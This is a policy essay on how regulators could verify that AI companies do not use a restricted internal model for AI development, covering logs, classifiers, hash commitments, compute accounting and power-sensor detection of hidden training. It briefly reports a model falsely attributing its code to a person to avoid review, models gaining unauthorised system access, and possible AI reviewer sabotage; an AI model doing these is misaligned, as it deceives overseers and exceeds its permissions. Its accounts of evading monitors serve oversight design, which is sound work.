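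The results vary widely between programmes. Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in 2022 and 2023, about 80% were favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified. For weapons, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable. Neither figure measures how often buyers misuse American goods in general, because officials choose suspicious transactions to check. The State Department has also classed cases as unfavourable for problems such as a party missing from the licence, so an unfavourable result does not always mean that weapons were stolen.

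It is therefore hard to tell how well the checks work. The Inspector General's auditors concluded that BIS could not really measure how much the checks contributed to compliance. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes a new requirement to report annually to Congress on end-use checks, which may help. Prosecutions are too slow to be a useful measure. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the two years, only seven of which had closed, because a case usually takes four to five years.

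An AI regulator would find it much easier to choose whom to visit, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and it could inspect them all. The failures of record-keeping and follow-up are more relevant, since a small agency watching five companies could still lose evidence or fail to read a suspicious result.

### What a visit can establish

At the hip factory, the officer can match the milling machine's serial number to the invoice to confirm that the machine is where it should be. The officer can also confirm that the company is real, has the staff and materials to make implants, and is producing them, consistent with the declared use.

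None of that proves what the machine has been used to make. Suppose it cuts missile parts on five days of the year and implants on the rest. An officer who arrived unannounced on a random day would have a 1.4% chance of seeing the forbidden work. With advance notice, which BIS usually gives, the chance is close to zero. Stored cutting programs and records of metal purchases might reveal more, but only to someone who knows how to interpret them. GAO found in 2004 that officials often did not check licence conditions and lacked the technical training to assess compliance.

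Some manufacturers fit their machine tools with sensors that lock the controls if someone moves the machine, and only the manufacturer can unlock them. This makes it harder to divert the machine to another factory, but doesn't restrict what it cuts in its current one.

Know-how is even harder to track. An engineer who learns a machining technique on the licensed machine can use it on another one, and the officer will still find the licensed machine where the licence requires it to be. Similarly, if a researcher uses a restricted model to find a better training method, the method can spread through the company as a few paragraphs of text, which someone could miss even after checking every copy of the model.

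### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

The closest export-control precedent for AI is a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. American law had long restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), they could do this because BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export.

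The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds section 744.24 to the regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

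A significant volume means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the limit also applies across data centres that share work as a single system, so an operator cannot stay below it by spreading a customer's work across several linked buildings.

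The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for European customers and later starts supplying a Chinese company above the threshold, the operator needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by mid-February 2027 or face future export restrictions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) also reports a separate licence requirement for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this second requirement if they file monthly reports.

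The operator's main task is to find out who its customers are, including anyone who owns or controls them indirectly. It can ask for ownership documents, compare them with company registers and trace who pays the bills. But owners can be hard to identify even inside the United States. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one customer that had changed its name after the US government blacklisted its Chinese parent, and another that was among Nvidia's "preferred partners".

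The number of chips each customer uses is easier to check, because an operator has to know it to send a bill. An inspector could compare the bills with the machines and contracts.

For most customers, the operator does not have to know what the computing is for. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training or running advanced models, so the rule treats the two the same. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts people see online. A Chinese retailer can rent chips above the threshold for that purpose without triggering the requirement, so the operator has to judge whether the retailer is really running a recommender system or training a language model.

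The operator could demand a signed statement of use, reserve the right to audit the customer, and watch for chip activity that doesn't fit the stated use. This exemption is the part of the rule most like a restriction on internal models. It is also the easiest part for a customer to abuse, because the ownership papers and bills would look the same whether or not the statement was true.

The threshold would not work well for rules on internal AI models, because valuable AI research can need few chips. A company could use far fewer than 760 H100s to do AI development with a forbidden model and still gain a great deal.

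### A model that never leaves the company

An export control can work partly because the item is sold to someone else, which doesn't happen when a developer uses its own model internally. In an export sale, the seller has its own records and can lose its export rights if it ignores warning signs, and the government has a chance to refuse the shipment.

| | Milling machine sold abroad | Chips rented to a Chinese company | Model used by its developer |
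|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Manufacturer | Data-centre operator | The developer |
| Natural point for approval | Shipment | Chip delivery or start of access | Start of staff access |
| Records held by someone else | Invoices, shipping papers, customs data | Contracts, bills, chip allocations | Possibly a cloud provider's records |
| What an inspector can check most easily | Location and user | Ownership and volume | Staff permissions |

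Existing export law does little to restrict the internal use of AI models for AI development. When an American company runs a model on its own servers in the United States for American staff, it exports nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) included a control on the weights of advanced models, but BIS never enforced the framework and has rescinded it. The control restricted where the weights could be sent, so it would not have stopped a company in California from using them to build a successor.

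One older part of the regulations applies within companies. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country. Many companies therefore keep lists of who may see which designs. An AI rule based on teams and systems could use the same approach, with the company recording who may use a new model and for which projects. However, the purpose of a request to the model is often undocumented, unlike an employee's citizenship.

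A company could also imitate a sale internally. Its security department would hold the new model and release it to a team only after the team leader had signed an end-use statement. This would create useful records and make it harder for a researcher to claim ignorance of the rule. But the security and research departments answer to the same chief executive, who may want the research done. The statement would be more valuable if the team leader also had to send it to a regulator, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime.

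A regulator would learn less from visiting an AI company than from visiting the hip factory, because the company already admits having the model, and the forbidden work looks like its ordinary business. The visit would mainly help the regulator check permissions and interview staff.

### Could a cloud provider be the third party?

Some AI companies rent much of their computing power. Anthropic, for instance, is a large customer of Amazon and Google. The cloud provider resembles the exporter in some ways, because it supplies something the AI company needs, keeps its own records and can cut off access.

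Inspectors could check a declaration against the provider's records. Suppose the AI company reports that, during a 14-day wait, it ran its new model on 500 chips for security testing only. If the provider's bills showed 3,000 chips assigned to the project, the company would have to explain the other 2,500. Editing its own books would not remove the discrepancy, because the company could not change the provider's records, just as the ink factory could not change its supplier's.

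But the provider normally has no reason to read what its customer's staff ask a model, and the customer may encrypt the data or forbid the provider from reading it. The provider could not tell the purpose from the bill either. Measurements of how the chips behave can help distinguish training from inference, but permitted and forbidden requests to a finished model are both inference.

The provider would be more useful if it controlled access to the new model. It could put the model on separate machines, admit only the accounts of registered security and product staff, and block connections to the machines used for training. Its records would show any attempt to add a researcher's account or open a blocked connection. An approved user could still copy useful code by hand, but the easiest way to cheat, which is for researchers to use the new model in their normal tools, would leave evidence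 outside the company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a way for the bureau to approve data-centre operators in advance as recipients of controlled chips. Congress could set up a similar system for domestic providers, who would have to keep access records and accept inspections to be approved. It would also need to legally require them to report what they knew, under the same broad definition of knowledge that applies to exporters. Without that requirement, a provider would have little reason to report one of its largest customers and risk the relationship.

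The provider's independence would still be a problem. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic with chips, owns part of the company and competes with it through Gemini. It might overlook a breach to protect its investment, or learn Anthropic's research plans while checking for breaches. A regulator could reduce the second risk by having the provider send access records directly to an inspector and keep them from its own AI researchers. Checks would also be harder when a company uses several providers, since each sees only part of the work. An inspector would have to combine their records to notice that a model supposedly confined to one provider's machines was also running on another's.

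Google also trains and runs its own models in its own data centres, so Gemini has no outside provider. Meta owns many of the data centres it uses. A rule that relied on cloud providers would therefore be strictest on companies that rent, and might encourage them to build their own data centres. To treat companies that own their data centres equally, a regulator could require them to let an independent firm operate the system that controls access to a new model. The firm would need to hold the access records and have the power to refuse requests from the company's own staff, but it wouldn't need to own the computers.

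## Records of what a model was asked to do

An independent firm that controlled access to a new model would know who had used it and when. An inspector would need the AI company's other records to learn what the model had been used for. AI companies keep many such records because their engineers use them to trace bugs and repeat experiments. If the records are complete and unaltered, which inspectors can partly check by measuring computing power, an inspector could see exactly what people asked the model to do, but often not why.

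### What each record contains

Practice varies between companies, so the table gives only what is common in the software industry.

| Record | Contents | Usual keeper | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage log | Requests, replies, tools the model called, account, time and model version | The team that runs the model | Weeks or months |
| Access record | Who could use a model or system, who approved it, and each login | Security staff, sometimes with an outside login service | Often a year or more |
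| Code repository | Every saved change to a program, with its author, date and reviewer | Engineers, sometimes on an outside host | As long as the program is in use |
| Experiment tracker | Settings, data, code version and results of each training run | Research teams | Often years, unless someone deletes an entry |
| Research plans | Proposals, meeting notes and messages about what to try next | Researchers and their managers | Unpredictable, since some companies delete messages automatically |

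The usage log is the only record that contains the forbidden act itself, and it may be the first to be deleted. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day limit on keeping certain business customers' prompts to its most capable models and the models' replies. Anthropic then deletes the text unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. The policy doesn't cover Anthropic's own staff. If their logs were kept for the same period, an inspector would have about two weeks after a 14-day wait ended to read a request made on its first day. But a state office that checked compliance once a quarter would find about two-thirds of the quarter's logs gone.

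Access records are most useful for distinguishing AI development from other work when the rule names specific teams and systems, because a login by someone on a barred team is then itself a breach. They don't show what an approved user did after logging in.

A change to the pretraining program in a code repository is almost always AI development, so what remains is to establish whether the restricted model helped write it. The author's name on the change is weak evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude tried to claim that a person had written its code, to avoid a second review. The software that runs the model should therefore label the model's code automatically, and neither the model nor an employee should be able to remove the label.

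Nearly everything recorded in an experiment tracker is AI development. The tracker usually records which account started a training run, but not where the idea for the run came from. If a researcher asked the restricted model which experiment to try and then entered the settings by hand, the entry would look like any other.

Research plans are the most direct evidence of what a model was meant to be used for. Scher points out that research is difficult and that people benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. A plan that assigned the new model to improve training data would be strong evidence of a breach, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence of compliance, since people who know they are breaking a rule tend to write less down.

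An inspector could also combine the records by working backward from the training code. If staff made 2,000 changes to that code during a wait, software could compare each change with everything the restricted model wrote in that time. A long match would show that the model's work had entered AI development, even if the model had originally written the code for something else, such as a customer-support project. The comparison would miss code that staff had rewritten, and ideas they had read and remembered.

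Current law gives inspectors few records of what a model was asked to do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that the California and New York laws provide no way to independently verify what companies report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let regulators request code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that regulators would first have to know which companies to investigate, but this is a minor problem for a rule that covers five well-known companies.

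### Automated screening

Inspectors can't read every request, so most proposals rely on a classifier that reads each request, usually with some of the surrounding conversation, and estimates how likely it is to be forbidden. A person or a more capable model then examines any request that scores above a set threshold. Scher suggests screening code, experiment logs and research documents the same way, and giving inspectors only the findings relevant to compliance. An inspector might learn, for example, that a program contains a new training algorithm, but not how the algorithm works.

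Anthropic already screens its customers' requests for help with AI development. When it released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it added classifiers for work that could accelerate frontier AI, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. At first, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes an angry response from AI researchers, including some who usually side with the company. Anthropic apologised the next day and made the restriction visible. Its apps now pass a flagged request to an older model and notify the user.

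It is unclear how accurate these classifiers are. Anthropic estimated that the covert version would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It expected those requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original system card, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These figures don't measure how often the classifiers would be right. According to the revised card, Anthropic put robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterward.

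Secrecy also affects accuracy. Anthropic explained, in a statement that Mowshowitz also quotes, that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms than a visible one, which has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. An inspector who kept a classifier's details from the company's staff would have the same advantage. Before accepting a finding against itself, the company could still reasonably want to know how the classifier worked.

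Better measurements exist for other subjects. In early 2025, Anthropic tested classifiers meant to block help with weapons such as chemical agents. The classifiers stopped more than 95% of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around the safeguards, and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. This is encouraging, but questions about nerve agents stand out from everyday requests far more than questions about training code do at an AI company.

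The number of alerts also depends heavily on how developers tune a classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against hacking and accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless uses. Whoever sets the classifier's threshold therefore has a lot of control over what an inspector sees. The inspector should set it, or at least test the classifier regularly by planting forbidden requests and counting how many it catches.

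Companies also screen their own agents' work, mainly to catch misbehaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic then extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of agents based on frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Offline monitoring reviews an agent's work afterward, so it doesn't stop the agent mid-task. The contents list of an Anthropic risk report also includes AI-assisted review of code changes under blocking measures. The Next Web has reported gaps in this kind of monitoring and logging.

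An end-use rule could build on these systems. Scher expects that it would be easy to add AI research to the list of things they look for, but much harder to prove to an outsider that they cover everything. Adding AI research may be harder than Scher expects at an AI company, because so much permitted work there resembles the forbidden kind.

### Ten million requests a day

Suppose a company's staff and agents send a restricted model 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 1,000 is forbidden. There are then 10,000 forbidden requests and 9,990,000 permitted ones. A classifier that detects 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the permitted ones would produce

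10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500 true alerts

9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900 false alerts.

Under 9% of the 109,400 alerts are real, because there are 999 permitted requests for every forbidden one. Even a low false-alarm rate on the permitted requests therefore produces more alerts than the breaches do. If that rate were 0.38%, as in the 2025 weapons test, about 20% of the alerts would be real. At five minutes per alert, checking all 109,400 would take more than 1,100 people a full working day.

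A larger share of alerts are correct when cheating is more common. If 1 request in 10 were forbidden, about 91% of the same classifier's alerts would be correct, so a company that ignored the rule completely would be easy to catch.

An inspector can look at a random sample of requests to find out whether breaches are happening at all. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden, a sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one forbidden request (1 − 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.95), and on average it contains three.

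Sampling the alerts is even quicker. Nearly 9% of them are real, so a random sample of 33 also has a 95% chance of including at least one real alert. The many false alarms are a serious problem for anyone trying to find every breach, but much less so for an inspector who needs to find only one.

Rare breaches are harder to detect. If only 100 of the day's 10 million requests were forbidden, the inspector would need to check a random sample of about 300,000 requests, or about 3,150 alerts. Even 100 requests could include something valuable, such as the design of a better training method.

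A short program can easily choose a random sample, but the calculations also assume that the reader will recognise every forbidden request in it. If the reader recognised only half of them, the sample would have to be twice as large. If the reader also wrongly suspected 1% of permitted requests, the sample of 3,000 would produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real breaches. An inspector could follow up all 33 cases, but rereading the requests might not settle any of them.

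### Why purpose is hard to recognise

As with evaluations, one request can serve several purposes. A request for a program that scores answers to mathematics problems could be worded identically whether the program is for a tutoring service, a safety test or reinforcement learning.

The scale of a project can be just as hard to see. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov objects to Anthropic's customer classifiers because code for training on many chips looks the same whether it is for a frontier system or a small model. The objection is strongest when a classifier receives only a piece of code. An inspector inside a company could also find out which machines ran the code, and a program that ran on 50,000 chips was probably not for a small model.

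The log of a single request lacks much of the context. Two colleagues may have agreed on the purpose in person, or an agent may have received it hours earlier from another agent. Kwon and Casper point out that employees can sometimes change the standing instructions of internal models, and that these models may call on one another with little human oversight. One agent's record may then contain only a small technical task, with the reason for it stored somewhere else.

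AI companies have run into the same difficulty when looking for misuse by customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that harmful intentions often become clear only when one views several interactions together. Anthropic justified keeping customers' requests for 30 days by saying that some attacks consist of hundreds of slightly different attempts. But AI development has few parts as recognisable as, say, the stolen passwords in a cyberattack, so an inspector with the whole sequence of requests might still have to guess what the work was for.

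Dividing a task into pieces can hide its purpose, but good engineers and agents divide tasks anyway, so an inspector can't treat the division itself as suspicious. Honest people also often mislabel their work, and may leave last week's project name on this week's tasks. If an inspector treated every wrong label as an attempt to cheat, most of the cases would involve carelessness, but excusing them all would give a dishonest company an easy defence. An inspector could reasonably look for a pattern, such as many wrong labels that all conceal work by the training staff.

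### Making staff state the purpose first

An inspector would have to guess less if the company stated the purpose before anyone used the model. Each permitted project would get a number, and the model would accept only requests that included one. When an agent delegated part of its work to another agent, it would pass the number along, and the number would stay attached to any resulting code. The inspector could then read all the requests for a project together.

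This would also make the inspector's job easier. It may be impossible to tell what a request to speed up a training calculation is for, but anyone with some technical knowledge can see that it doesn't belong in a project to translate help pages. A classifier given the project's description could make the same comparison. The method would work only if descriptions were specific, so a regulator would have to reject a project described only as "general engineering".

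Scher's proposal for registering research in advance has a similar purpose. He compares it to the ethics boards that review studies on people and to the approval of clinical trials, but expects automation to make it much faster. It would have to be, because if someone discovered a serious security flaw on day 4 of a 14-day wait, the company would need to register a repair project within minutes.

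According to Scher, the main weakness is that nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to. This matters less if the wait is short, because the company would mostly be registering work it already understands, such as customer support and security testing.

Registration makes it riskier to label a project falsely, especially if false labels carry a penalty. Scher cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports, with criminal penalties for false statements. Another part of the act allows up to 20 years in prison for falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation. An AI law could similarly require a senior executive to certify the project list, and could punish anyone who knowingly entered a false purpose. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person knew, so an engineer who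 mislabeled a project through carelessness would face little risk of punishment. A large deception would also require false labels from many people, and any of them might later reveal it.

The company should also be unable to alter its records once it knows what an inspector wants to see. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which inspectors could audit later. Usage logs could be handled the same way. The method relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody can feasibly find a different file that gives the same string, so a company can use the string to commit to a file's contents without revealing them.

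At the end of each day, the company would compute a hash for every request in its log. It would then join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat this until one string remained, which it would send to the inspector. The inspector would choose which entries to examine only after receiving that string. To prove that an entry was one of the day's 10 million, the company would have to show that entry and about 24 hashes, and could keep the rest of the log private. If anyone had changed the entry after the string was sent, the final string would no longer match. The inspector could therefore detect whether the company had later changed the stated purpose of a request, but not whether that purpose was false from the beginning.

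### Trade secrets, privacy and security

A complete log of what researchers ask a model would contain unreleased code, failed experiments and plans for the next model, making it one of the most valuable documents an AI company owns. If a regulator kept a copy, spies and rival companies would have a second place to steal it from. A leak could defeat the purpose of the rule by helping other developers move faster.

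Employees also have reasons to worry. People ask AI models about their health or a dispute with their manager, sometimes from a work account. Someone preparing to report wrongdoing might use a model to draft the complaint. Scher's list of possible measures includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, and he warns that without proper safeguards such measures could enable political repression or excessive surveillance. A 14-day rule about one model doesn't justify such broad monitoring. It requires records of how people used that model and of changes to the training systems. Staff could take private questions to another model.

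Companies have recently designed ways to screen their customers' records without reading them. Anthropic developed one with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which records can stay in storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Automated systems look for signs of serious misuse across many sessions and send any alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, but a customer can choose to share more to dispute it.

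An inspector could adapt these designs by treating the AI company as the customer. The log would stay on the company's computers, and the inspector would receive each alert's category, severity and project number. Anthropic's practice of sending alerts only to the customer would have to change, because otherwise the AI company would be investigating itself.

An inspector could open an inquiry knowing only an alert's category and severity, but would need to read some of the flagged requests to finish it, perhaps in a secure room at the company. With the figures used earlier, reading the requests behind 33 alerts would reveal about 0.0003% of the day's requests. Managed access could cover any that contained a valuable secret.

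The company would also need protection from the inspector. Anthropic's rules for customer data offer an example. Only a small group of approved reviewers may read a conversation, and each time they do, the access is recorded in a log that they cannot alter. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that anyone who sends private data to an AI service deserves to know where the service stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it, and an AI company could fairly ask an inspector the same questions.

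Outsiders have already worked with sensitive evidence of this kind. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public evidence, so that readers could see which parts they had to take on trust. An inspector would also need the power to choose which records to examine.

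IFP recommends that companies voluntarily publish the scale of the tasks they delegate to AI, how often people review the work, and how the company divides its computing power. It considers the commercial risk manageable because the leading companies probably know most of the industry-wide technical figures already, though it would keep some recent breakthroughs confidential. The published information would help an inspector judge what normal use looks like, but it wouldn't expose a breach on a particular day.

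Encryption doesn't remove the need for trust in automated review, because the screening software must be able to read the requests. The company has to trust that the software won't leak them, and the inspector has to trust that the company is running the agreed version on every request. Scher adds that an AI reviewer might be fooled, do the job badly or deliberately sabotage it. Sabotage is a particular problem if the most capable reviewer available is a model made by the company under inspection. A model with public weights, which both sides could examine, might be a better choice even if it missed more violations.

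Rival governments would find that trust especially hard to establish. Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI systems trusted by both sides could inspect sensitive information. But they consider no AI verification technology mature and estimate that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. A rule within one country could start with simpler methods. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may already make domestic enforcement feasible. For example, an American regulator could send security-cleared staff to read a sample of records at the company's offices, and prosecute anyone who leaked them.

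## Accounting for computing power

An inspector who samples a usage log can find a forbidden request only if the company logged it. A company could run a second copy of the restricted model with logging switched off, and forbidden requests to that copy would not appear in the first copy's log. But the second copy would still need chips and electricity. If the inspector knew how much computing the company had done, and the logged work accounted for all of it, the inspector could rule out an unlogged copy.

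*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting. A verifier estimates how much AI computing power a company has used and checks that the uses the company declared account for a high fraction of it. The calculation is like the one for the ink factory, but in chip-hours instead of tonnes.

### From a chip count to a residual

Suppose a company has 500,000 chips. An inspector can establish that number quite precisely by comparing invoices and rental contracts with the serial numbers in the racks. The chips provide 500,000 × 24 = 12 million chip-hours a day. The inspector then measures how active the chips were and subtracts the jobs that the company has declared. For one day, in millions of chip-hours, the account might look like this:

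| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available | 12.0 |
| Training and experiments | −5.5 |
| Serving customers | −5.0 |
| Registered uses of the new model | −0.3 |
| Idle or under repair | −0.9 |
| Unexplained residual | 0.3 |

The unexplained work takes up 2.5% of capacity, equal to 12,500 chips working all day. Crashed jobs and wrong labels could account for it, but so could a hidden copy of the model. The inspector would find out which machines did the work, ask the company about them, and look for a pattern over several days.

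A dishonest company could shrink the residual by reporting busy chips as idle, or by claiming that a training job took 100,000 chip-hours when it took 90,000. Activity measurements can expose chips falsely reported as idle. Overstated chip-hours are harder to detect, because the inspector has to know how much computing the job should have needed. The inspector could assume that every declared job ran efficiently, but the residual would then include any real inefficiency, which is substantial even at honest companies.

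According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a data centre operator would mainly argue that too little unverified computing power remains for a violation. This argument is good for rules about large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks, but less convincing when a violation needs few chips.

### What power, traffic and counters reveal

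Training and inference use the same chips differently. Inference only runs data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's weights and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. It then updates the weights. In a large training run, thousands of chips go through these steps together and exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second.

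Chips already have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect.

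A more basic weakness of counters is that the company's own software reads them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that a company could replay the readings from a permitted job while running a hidden one. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200, a recent Nvidia chip. From 930 five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were new to it.

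Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to fool the sensor. The most successful disguise trained only a small part of the model and mixed the training with ordinary inference. Software prepared for other disguises detected it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a test for the brief drop in power during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises they tried slowed training by 28% to 69%.

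Software that learns to detect hidden training from known disguises may miss a new one. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) avoided this problem by learning only from permitted work and flagging anything that looked different. The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 while it was idle, running a small model or training that model. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained disguised training. On the test day, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

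At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 500,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 57,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is uncertain, because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. A company could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows in those recordings, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with real training.

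A single power meter for the whole data centre would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and looked for the regular rhythm of training in its readings. With two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator who varied the amount of work in each step could hide training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of those runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. The detection rates come from simulations, and readings from real data centres may be less regular.

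Network traffic also helps distinguish training from inference, because chips that train a model together exchange much more data than chips that answer requests. An inspector could limit the capacity of the cables between chips, which would make a large training run impractical but still allow inference. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* indicate that such limits have this effect.

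Measuring the amount of computing is harder than identifying its type, because the energy cost of an operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that one 16-bit operation on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), largely depending on the numbers involved. A simpler 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51. A company could therefore do its declared work at the lower cost, let the inspector assume the higher one, and use the difference for about two hidden operations per declared operation:

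(2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 2.1.

The trick also works only if the chip has spare time for the hidden work. Even so, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that an inspector who knew only the power draw and the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run faster. This worst case may be impossible to reach, but in a test they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity.

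If the inspector also re-ran the declared work to measure how much energy it uses, the worst case would fall to 0.34. It would fall further, to 0.059, if the hidden work also had to resemble one of two realistic model workloads and the inspector knew more about the chip's idle power. But re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the chip's clock speed, and there is no ready-to-use method for checking it.

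### Why research looks like customer service

None of these measurements can distinguish a researcher's request from a customer's, because both are inference. In both cases, the model reads the request and then writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The work depends on the model's size, the length of the text and how many requests the chip handles at once.

Software that serves many users also combines their requests into batches, and adds or removes requests at every step. A single power reading may therefore cover both a customer's request for a recipe and a researcher's request for training code. Research agents tend to work through long files and hold long conversations, but so do the coding agents that companies sell to customers.

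Kimpson's detector would not help, because an alarm means only that the work is unlike what the company declared. If the company had declared security testing with the new model, using that model for research would produce much the same signal.

A sensor might instead reveal which model was running. Researchers have reconstructed the structure of AI models from the magnetic field around a chip, so an inspector could perhaps detect a restricted model on a machine where it wasn't allowed. But if the restricted model differed from its predecessor only in its weights, the two models' signals would probably be very similar.

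*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that overall figures, such as the split between training and inference, provide little information about compliance, and that inspectors need evidence about individual jobs. This seems right for an end-use restriction. A monthly report like the one SB 27 would require could be accurate and still count forbidden research as inference.

### Tying the log to the computation

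The inspector therefore still needs the log to learn what the model was doing, and a way to check the log against what the chips did. The hashes described earlier can show that nobody changed an entry after the company committed to it, but not that the entry was genuine.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes placing a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world to keep a fingerprint of each request and reply. The company would later have to produce a message to match each fingerprint. But the proposal focuses on customers' traffic, and an agent working inside the data centre might never send anything across the outer boundary. To cover internal use, the inspector would need similar devices around the machines that run the restricted model.

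An inspector could also re-run a random sample of the logged requests on machines they trust. Simply repeating a request rarely works, because small rounding differences can change the reply. In one study, 1,000 runs of the same request produced 80 different replies, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by giving both machines the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. More than 98% of tokens then match, and the few differences follow a recognisable pattern. With 300 tokens of output, the method could distinguish a full model from a compressed version almost perfectly.

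Checking a reply also takes less computing than writing it, because the trusted machine already has the full text and can process all the tokens together, which is often three to five times as fast. Re-running 1% of a log would therefore take about 0.2% to 0.3% as much computing as the original work. Keeping the trusted machines secure would require additional resources.

This makes it hard to cover up research with fake entries. Suppose a company deletes 1,000 research requests from its log and replaces them with 1,000 invented customer questions. Each invented reply has to be one the model would have given, so the company has to run the model to produce it. That run uses additional computing power, and the computing power used for the research remains unexplained. To stop the company from reusing old replies, the inspector could supply a new seed for each request.

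Re-running the sampled entries shows that they are genuine, but it cannot reveal requests that the company never logged. To detect those, the inspector has to add up the computing power that all the logged entries should have used and compare the total with the measured activity. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that would also tie each run of the model to a particular chip and time, so that a company couldn't use one job to account for the activity of two chips.

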